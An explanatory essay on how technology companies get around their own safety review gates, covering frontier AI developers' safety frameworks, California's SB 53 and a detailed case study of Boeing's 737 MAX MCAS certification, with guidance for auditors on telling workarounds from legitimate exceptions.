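# How technology companies get around their own safety gates, and how to check for it

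## What a safety gate is and what counts as getting around it

A safety gate is a formal review that a product must pass before a defined step, such as public release, and the people who run it can stop that step. Regulators run some gates. An aviation authority must certify an aircraft type before airlines may carry passengers in it, and a medicines agency must approve a drug before pharmacies may sell it. AI companies mostly review their own products. The best-known AI gates belong to frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

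These firms describe their gates in safety frameworks, which are published policies that list the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the safeguards it applies when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that their shared components include capability thresholds and conditions for halting a deployment.

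A gate can become ineffective even if its written rule doesn't change. Staff can give the product a name the rule does not cover, show it to a small group first, use it only inside the company, interpret a limit loosely, or hold the review too late for anyone to act on the result. Each is a workaround, meaning a way of taking the step without the review the gate exists to impose, whether or not anyone breaks a rule.

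### The five parts of a gate

Every gate has a trigger, the condition that makes the review compulsory. It also needs evidence for the reviewers to read, a person who decides, the power to stop the launch, and enough time to use it.

An invented company, used here as an example, sells a chat assistant to banks. Under its one-paragraph safety rule, the product team must give a safety panel a report of test results before any new model reaches customers. The panel has ten working days to review the report. The head of safety chairs the panel and makes the decision, and no model ships without her signature. The company wants to launch version 5 on 1 June. This version can move money between a customer's accounts.

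The trigger depends on the words "new model" and "customers". If the product team calls the release version 4.9 and describes it as an update, it doesn't count as a new model and nobody has to convene the panel. The team could also let two friendly banks try the assistant in April as "testing partners" rather than customers. Either way, account-holders can lose money. An auditor should therefore compare the trigger with exposure, the point at which the product can affect people or systems outside the development team. The gate is in the wrong place if exposure comes before the trigger.

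Suppose the team does convene the panel and gives it a long, honest report on the March build, but engineers added the money-moving function in April. The report therefore omits the feature that can do the most harm. (MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, also changed after Boeing had first assessed its hazards.) Evidence about AI models has another weakness. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points to a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, so a product team has real latitude in choosing which tests count.

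A company can also change who controls the decision while the signature line looks the same. When the head of safety goes on leave, the product chief might name a deputy from the launch team to sign for her. Or the chief executive might move her department under the product chief, whose bonus depends on the June launch date.

The panel may lack the power to stop the company. The company may treat the panel's refusal as advice and launch anyway, with a list of "open items" to address over the summer. Or the panel may be able to veto the June launch but not withdraw the access that the two testing partners have had since April.

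Review time is the easiest part of a safety gate to take away. The team delivers its report on 28 May, so the panel's ten working days run into the second week of June. Marketing has already booked the launch event. The head of safety can insist on the full ten days, but she would then be blamed for cancelling the launch.

These failures leave different traces. An empty trigger leaves no file, and the panel's minutes will look clean. To find it, an auditor has to start with a list of everything that reached users and check which items have a file. When the panel has lost its power to stop a release, there is often a thick file of objections that changed nothing.

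### The review bodies at AI developers

Microsoft and OpenAI shared one of the earliest formal safety gates for frontier models. In response to a request from the UK government, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes the two companies had set up in 2021. The board reviewed models that reached jointly defined capability thresholds, before their first release or later deployment in products. Staff prepared detailed documents on how they had mapped and measured the risks, with adversarial testing and outside evaluations "as appropriate". The companies used the process for several models, including GPT-4, and Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product. Microsoft's description of the board does not mention a voting rule, a veto or a minimum review time. The joint board at least involved a second company's staff in the review, but both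 companies stood to gain from the same launches.

OpenAI set up its gate in December 2023, when it published its first framework (OpenAI, 2023) and created the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company staff. Under that framework, OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" risk or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced these risk limits with a judgement about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

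The trigger in the 2025 version appears broad. It covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. The examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, significant agents that it uses only internally, and major changes in how it offers an existing model. Incremental updates count only if they bring "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability, so someone has to test an update before knowing whether the rule applies. The advisory group settles unclear cases.

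The evidence comes in two documents. A Capabilities Report collects the results of automated tests, and the group can ask for deeper work, such as having experts try to misuse the model. If a model crosses a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways harm could occur, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and the risk that remains. OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do in the world, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

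The advisory group makes recommendations, and "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decisions. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and appoints its members to one-year terms. It can decide without the group's participation, and under the framework the group has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The framework provides a fast track for urgent risks and sets no minimum time for an ordinary review.

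On paper, the person who accepts the remaining risk also runs the company that wants the launch. The board is the independent check, and it works only if directors learn of a decision early enough to reverse it. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, written when the second version appeared, reported that the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter chaired the committee, that chief executive Sam Altman no longer sat on it, and that OpenAI had not named the advisory group's members in the framework. The 2023 framework gave the work of preparing the evidence to a dedicated preparedness team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains. Whichever account is right, an auditor with access to records can check who wrote the most recent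 reports and whom those authors answer to.

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two thresholds and a level that no earlier OpenAI model had received. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls of a matching standard. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused two weeks of deployment-focused training and was keeping its largest planned run of that type on hold. Judging the Astra decisions requires the exact text in force on each date and whatever standard for Critical safeguards OpenAI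 had written by then.

The nature of Anthropic's gate has changed more. Under the second version of its policy, in force from October 2024, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards sufficed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic declines to commit to following the industry-wide recommendations by itself. Its stated reason is that if one careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

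Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports in place of fixed safeguard levels. These set out capabilities, threats and safeguards, along with the company's reasoning on whether the benefits justify the risk. For its most capable models, Anthropic commits to review by at least one disinterested outside party. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other developers already cause. The trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic.

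Of the five parts, the evidence is now more detailed and the advance promise to stop is weaker. A promise a company can keep may be better than a stricter one it would drop under pressure. But a "strong argument" for safety is harder to audit than a pass mark, and Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment.

Under the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find that case adequate before an external launch. The third version also extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The February 2025 version gave three internal councils as examples of the deciding body but didn't specify which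 of them decides. It therefore tells outside readers little about the third part of the gate, the person who decides.

### What makes a company's own framework binding

Until recently, a safety framework was a public promise that a company could break with few legal consequences. California changed this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its framework duties apply to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

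*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, mainly requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines its thresholds, how it reviews risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and which internal governance practices ensure that all this happens. The company writes its own rules and the state can then hold it to them, but the law does not set a threshold, specify who decides or require a minimum time for review. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the approach "very light-touch".

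Several further duties give an auditor something to check:

- Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes.
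- If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
- It may redact published documents for reasons such as trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

The law also bars materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Under Section 22757.15 of the same code, only the state's Attorney General can sue over violations, which include a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

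The good-faith exemption gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, which is awkward for a transparency law. If a sentence in a framework can be read two ways, a company that acted on the looser reading can argue that its statements were reasonable. The dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex depends on how one such sentence is read. A developer with a precise framework has less room for that defence.

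SB 53 may not bind a company to every safety framework it publishes. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework for SB 53. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The top cybersecurity tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, but only the Preparedness Framework includes the instruction to halt further development. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and internal use only "in some cases". For details of who decides on a deployment, it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, and lawyers could argue over whether that reference makes the appendix binding. Anthropic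 likewise calls its policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate documents.

A company that breaches the better-known framework therefore does not automatically break California law. The breach may still matter legally, because SB 53 separately forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk in general. A company could violate that clause by claiming to have followed its voluntary framework when it knew it had not.

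### Telling a workaround from an exception

Sound safety gates need some flexibility. For example, a security flaw may have to be fixed before any panel can meet. An exception is a time-limited departure from the rule that someone requests in advance, with reasons, and an authorized person approves on the record. An open change of policy publicly replaces the rule for every later case. Five questions distinguish exceptions and open policy changes from workarounds.

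| Question | Exception | Open change of policy | Workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did someone ask beforehand? | Yes, before the step | The company announces the new rule before the first launch it affects | No, or only after the step |
| Is there a written record? | A dated request and a dated decision | A new version with a list of changes | Often only the launch itself, or a note from later |
| Does the record give reasons? | Reasons for this one case | Reasons for all future cases | None, or an argument that the rule never applied |
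| What limits the departure? | A named product, set of users and end date | The new rule binds every later launch equally | Nothing |
| Who decided? | Someone without a stake in the launch | The body entitled to change the rule | The team that wanted to launch |

Suppose the bank-software company's product chief writes on 10 May to ask for early access for two banks. The product chief proposes to cap transfers at 50 dollars and end the access after four weeks, and explains why the test needs real accounts. If the board's risk committee, whose members earn nothing from the launch, agrees in writing before the access begins, it is an exception. If the banks get the same access first and the product chief explains it to the committee afterwards, in June, it is a workaround, even if no account-holder loses money.

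Almost everyone at a technology company owns shares in it, so a more practical way to answer the question about stakes is to ask whether the decider's pay, promotion or reporting line depends on the launch date. By that measure, OpenAI's normal procedure would fail as a way of granting exceptions, because the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision unless the board steps in. The Preparedness Framework already includes an exception for when a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards, provided that it rigorously confirms the facts, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, acknowledges the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Those conditions satisfy the questions about reasons and records, and partly the one about limits, but the clause has no end date and no independent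 decider.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision is an example of an open policy change. Anthropic (2026) published the third version of its policy with its reasoning, and the policy describes how the new approach departs from the old commitments. Even critics who dislike the content know what changed and when. SB 53 requires less openness. A company has 30 days after changing its framework to publish a justification, so it could launch a model under the new text before explaining the change. An auditor should compare the date of each revision with the dates of the launches it made easier. Repeated exceptions also matter, because a company that grants the same exception at every launch has changed its policy without announcing it.

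### Why well-meaning staff get around gates

Three bodies of work in sociology and law explain how this happens among people who do not think of themselves as evading anything.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, and an organization without them looks illegitimate. Those structures often fit badly with the daily work. Organizations cope by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure for show while doing the work separately from it. They also avoid inspecting closely whether the two match, and rely on everyone assuming that their colleagues act in good faith. A safety framework is a likely candidate for decoupling because investors, governments and rival firms all expect to see one.

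Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber seals in the booster rockets had shown unexpected damage on earlier flights. Each time, engineers and managers analysed the damage, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and continued flying. They then used the damage they had accepted as the baseline for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The people involved largely followed their procedures, and doing so led them step by step to a launch that killed seven astronauts.

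Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan described a more deliberate practice, creative compliance, in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991). People who practise it use the letter of a rule to defeat its purpose. In off-balance-sheet finance, for example, a company kept debt out of its group's accounts by placing it in a vehicle that the company controlled. This broke no rule, because advisers had designed the vehicle to fall outside the legal definition of a subsidiary.

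The three accounts disagree about intent. McBarnet and Whelan describe people who understand what a rule is for and set out to escape it. Many observers assumed that NASA managers had likewise knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule, but Vaughan's evidence indicated that they believed the shuttle was safe to fly. Meyer and Rowan think individual motives explain little, because the pressure to look proper and the pressure to get work done would separate formal structure from practice whatever anyone intended. The remedies therefore differ. Creative compliance calls for penalties and for rules based on purpose and exposure. Penalties do little against normalized deviance, because nobody believes they are doing wrong. A new reviewer who compares today's limit with the original one may help more. If Meyer and Rowan are right, adding paperwork to bring practice into line with formal structure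 can widen the gap between them.

An auditor can sometimes use company records to distinguish these explanations. An email that proposes the name "version 4.9" to avoid the review required for a new model suggests creative compliance. A series of test reports in which the company accepts a slightly worse result each time fits Vaughan's account better. A panel that has met on schedule for two years without changing any launch looks like decoupling. The auditor can call any of these a workaround without first determining what anyone intended.

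## How MCAS passed through Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of a passenger jet that dates from 1967. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, certified it on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

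On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots could not recover. MCAS had gone through a formal safety gate, but several workarounds, most of them small, had left the FAA's reviewers with a poor understanding of what they were approving. The main account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after receiving an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

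### What MCAS did

Boeing began the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The new engines were too large for the old position under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. As a result, the nose tended to rise further when the aircraft was at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. This brought the wing closer to a stall, a loss of lift. In a wind-up turn, a tightening turn that test pilots must fly for certification, pilots also felt the control column slacken, but FAA rules require the force on the column to be smooth.

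Boeing's remedy was MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It activated when a sensor reported a high angle of attack while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) gives its purpose as keeping the MAX's handling consistent with that of earlier 737s. Boeing also needed MCAS for certification, because the MAX risked failing the handling rules without it, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

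The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one on any flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing had already built a version with more safeguards for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. According to the House committee, that version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

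### How Boeing and the FAA divided the work

Aviation authorities around the world use the expertise of the companies they regulate. Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, Boeing employees called authorized representatives decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of an aircraft comply with the rules, an arrangement known as delegated certification. Boeing pays these employees, but in this role they are supposed to represent the FAA.

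Boeing wrote certification plans describing how it would show compliance, and the FAA chose which findings to keep for its own engineers. By November 2016, four months before approval, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans to Boeing.

The FAA at first kept the authority to approve the two safety assessments that mattered most for MCAS. It reserved approval of the stabilizer assessment in April 2015. Boeing submitted that assessment in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted it and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a revision of the other assessment, which covered the automatic flight controls, because some information needed correcting, but it also delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The FAA certified the MAX two months later. Insurance Journal (2020), summarising the findings of the Transportation Department's inspector general,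 reported that FAA certification engineers first reviewed MCAS in detail after the Lion Air crash.

Investigators disagree about how far delegation was at fault. The House committee found that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that a high share of delegated work does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. It concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals independently, and that the FAA office responsible for Boeing may have had too few specialists. The history of the two assessments fits the Technical Review's explanation better. The FAA had initially picked the right documents to review itself, but handed them to Boeing in the last months before the certificate was due. An auditor would learn more from a list of which items moved from the regulator to the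 company, and when, than from the 87 per cent figure.

### The 2013 decision about a name

One of Boeing's main goals was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. The FAA has five levels of "differences training" for pilots switching between versions of an aircraft, from A to E. Level B can consist of a computer course and a test, while Level E requires a full simulator or a real aircraft. On 4 May 2013, Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told senior colleagues that changes connected with MCAS were among the threats to keeping training at Level B.

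Later that month, a group of Boeing employees discussed whether to keep the name MCAS. The 21 May entry in Boeing's tracking database reads "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost" and recommends looking into dropping the term and calling the function "revised speed trim". Speed trim was an existing 737 system that also moved the stabilizer automatically. According to an email of 7 June, staff would keep using the name MCAS inside the company but describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, because emphasising it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They checked the plan with an authorized representative, who agreed.

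The description was accurate, since MCAS is technically part of the speed trim system, but it was still a workaround because, according to the minutes, Boeing chose it to avoid extra scrutiny. Boeing disputes this reading. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, it wrote that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had called it new, and that the manager in charge had decided to keep the name. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed MCAS, but responds that the manager and the representative seem to have approved the whole plan, including how to describe MCAS externally.

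It is harder to show that the plan caused the FAA to focus on other parts of the plane. No senior Boeing officials attended the 2013 meeting, and some later documents called MCAS new. But the inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of speed trim that would operate only in limited conditions, and that the FAA therefore gave it no special attention. According to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*, FAA officials concentrated on areas they considered high-risk, such as the larger engines and the landing gear.

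The FAA can require an issue paper for an unusual design, a document in which the agency and the manufacturer agree on how to show that the design is safe. The MAX had 88 issue papers, and none was specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA specialists would probably have required one if they had known the details, and that it would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The review attributed the gap to information reaching disconnected groups in fragments. A misleading description would make this problem worse, because reviewers have less reason to piece together the details of a system that sounds familiar.

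### The hazard rating and the four-second pilot

A hazard classification rates how bad a system's failure would be. The worse the rating, the less likely the manufacturer must show the failure to be. The usual scale for airliners has four classes.

| Class | Typical effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
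| Major | Clearly smaller safety margins or a heavier workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

For the catastrophic class there is a further rule: no single failure may be able to cause the event, however unlikely that failure is.

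Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as minor. It rated an unwanted activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in a wind-up turn. Because none of these ratings was catastrophic, Boeing could let MCAS depend on one sensor.

Boeing also made the target for hazardous failures easier to meet. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing assumed that an airliner would be in the extreme part of its flight range only one-thousandth of the time, and multiplied the probability of an MCAS failure by that fraction. MCAS could then malfunction once in 10,000 flight hours and still meet the limit of one in 10 million. This made the limit for normal flight, where an MCAS failure was rated major, the stricter test, at one in 100,000. The review objected that multiplying by this fraction was not the standard industry method. In its view, the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing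 which flight tests to run, not for calculating whether a failure was rare enough.

The ratings also depended on how pilots would respond. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, or slightly more than one degree in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. The review found no studies to support the FAA's figures, which came from guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event.

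A failed sensor also sets off other alarms. On the Lion Air flight, it triggered the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and produced false speed and altitude readings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to MCAS amid the alerts that such a failure could cause.

In an email of 1 November 2012, an engineer discussed tests in Boeing's simulator in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn. One test pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutoff switch and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would be too slow and raise the rating from hazardous to catastrophic, but Boeing left it at hazardous.

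Boeing had good reason to test more pilots, because it was relying on a prompt reaction to keep the failure from being classed as catastrophic, and one of its two test pilots had been too slow. Still, a test of two pilots in one extreme manoeuvre is weak evidence about ordinary airline flying. The ten-second result appeared in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives worked on or received them. The House committee found no sign that any of these representatives told the FAA. Boeing replied that it had no duty to share the documents, and the committee agreed that the rules did not require it.

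Boeing had also considered a cockpit light for MCAS in 2012, but instead added its function to the existing speed trim warning. The light would have come on when MCAS failed to activate, so it would not have directly indicated the fault behind the crashes. But it would have made every MAX pilot aware that the system existed.

### The redesign of March 2016

MCAS was originally designed for high speeds. It acted only when the angle of attack and the g-force (which rises in a tight turn) were both high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In flight tests, Boeing's pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and normal g-force and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees.

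The redesign weakened the earlier safety argument in two ways. A false sensor reading could now trigger MCAS in ordinary flight, without the unusual g-force the original version required. MCAS could also keep pushing the nose down for about nine seconds, whereas the original version, at 0.27 degrees per second, would have reached its limit in just over two, before the pilot was assumed to react. Much more now depended on how quickly the pilot reacted, yet the House committee found that Boeing did not re-evaluate the system or analyse single and multiple failures after the redesign.

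Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager of the MAX programme, approved the change on 30 March 2016. Teal was the right person to make the decision, but he lacked the evidence he needed to make it properly. He later told the committee's staff that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported directly to him.

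Some engineers raised the risk of a sensor failure. In December 2015, an authorized representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot's adjustments, a Boeing engineer asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong. A colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was false. Another colleague wrote that the repeated activations were not a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim. Participants in a meeting on 22 June concluded that other systems would react to a sensor failure and that no redesign was needed.

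These exchanges look more like the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA than like a cover-up. People raised each concern openly, and colleagues gave a reason to carry on. Boeing acknowledged in a later presentation to the FAA that the reasoning about repeated activation was in a meeting email, not in the formal certification records. An outside reviewer who read only those records would not have learned that anyone had asked about repeated activation.

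FAA offices differed in what they knew about the expansion of MCAS. Boeing maintains that it told regulators about the expansion repeatedly and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. The inspector general's findings partly support this. Courthouse News reported that FAA employees involved in flight tests knew of the change, but the certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training said they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion. The inspector general also faulted Boeing for not submitting documents on the changes, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Anyone judging a claim that "the regulator was told" should therefore ask for the name of the person told and check whether that person had to approve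 anything.

### What pilots were not told

On 30 March 2016, a few hours after the redesign was approved, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA to ask that MCAS be removed from the flight crew's operating manual and training material. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". An FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign.

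The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew of it either. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about MCAS. A federal jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. The omission damaged the next review. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA board that set training requirements did not fully understand MCAS and so could not properly assess what pilots needed to learn.

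Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended the omission by arguing that manuals should help pilots fly the aircraft, not burden them with system details. That principle is reasonable for a system pilots never have to counteract, but the safety assessment relied on pilots to stop an MCAS malfunction while Boeing was asking to remove the explanation of MCAS from their manuals. Boeing expected pilots to treat the malfunction as a runaway stabilizer, for which they already had a procedure.

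Pilots could stop MCAS by switching off power to the stabilizer. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to do this. They landed safely. The captain did not mention in his maintenance report that they had switched off the power, so the next crew lacked an important clue. Even after the crash, Boeing's first bulletin to pilots, on 6 November 2018, and the FAA's emergency directive the next day did not mention MCAS. Boeing described it to airlines on 10 November.

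### The money and the pressure

Under a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. In January 2017, Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more. The House committee calculated that the discount could cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Boeing signed the contract more than five years before the FAA certified the aircraft, and it faced this potential liability in every later decision about how to describe MCAS.

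Managers also felt pressure from the schedule. MAX leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Teal received restricted Boeing shares after the first flight in 2016, in part for keeping to the timetable. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours of repeat testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money.

The authorized representatives were supposed to be insulated from these pressures. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, which a whistleblower gave to the committee, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review separately noted signs of such pressure. Boeing therefore had evidence, four months before certification, that many of the people exercising the FAA's authority inside the company did not feel free to use it, although the survey does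 not prove that anyone changed a finding because of pressure.

### Whether Boeing and the FAA followed the rules

Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. The FAA reviewed MCAS after the Lion Air crash. A draft report dated 8 February 2019, a month before the second crash, found gaps in Boeing's information but no "noncompliances". Teal told the House committee that the process itself had shown that the aircraft was safe.

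There is also a case for the first hazard rating. An unwanted activation was probably manageable if MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, needed unusual g-force to trigger, and the pilot reacted in four seconds. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, described the original MCAS as relatively benign and the later version as much more aggressive. On this view, Boeing's main error was to keep the analysis after its assumptions had stopped being true. But a pilot had already reacted slowly in a simulator in 2012, before the redesign, which cast doubt on the four-second assumption even for the original version.

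Of three official investigations, the one by the House majority staff had the widest access to internal emails and drew the harshest conclusions. The staff wrote of a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and of regulatory capture at the FAA, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it regulated. But they conceded that it was hard to know whether Boeing had removed MCAS from the manuals to deceive or out of poor judgement. The committee's senior Republicans read the inspector general's timeline more mildly. According to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, they thought the FAA had followed a process based on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-examine.

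The inspector general's first report had a narrower purpose, to establish a factual history, so it made no recommendations (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2020). The Transportation Secretary ordered it nine days after the second crash, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). A more critical second report, in February 2021, found the FAA's process inadequate for new systems on older aircraft models, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

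The Joint Authorities Technical Review, by an international team, focused more on the rules than on motives. It found that Boeing and the FAA had correctly treated the MAX as a variant of an existing aircraft under the rules then in force, but it also recommended that the FAA re-examine whether the MAX met three specific regulations, including the one on stalls. Its broader criticism was that the process examined each change separately. The angle-of-attack sensors had not changed from the previous 737, so nobody had to reassess them, even though new software made the consequences of a bad reading far more serious.

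All three investigations found that Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of something familiar, that the company's safety documents did not keep up with the redesign, and that FAA staff who needed complete information about MCAS did not have it. The findings differ mainly on intent, but a company can fix most of these faults without settling that question. If everyone did follow the rules, the approved aircraft's two crashes within five months are evidence that the rules were inadequate.

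### The door plug and the 2020 reform

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. Several of its provisions correspond closely to the failures over MCAS. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical system before it delegates findings about that system to the manufacturer. The FAA must also approve each of the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids managers to interfere with their work.

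Evidence of their effect is mixed. An expert panel required by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in penalties against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to sign off a MAX that the member had judged non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The law had not ended the pressure, but the member refused and the FAA learned of the incident.

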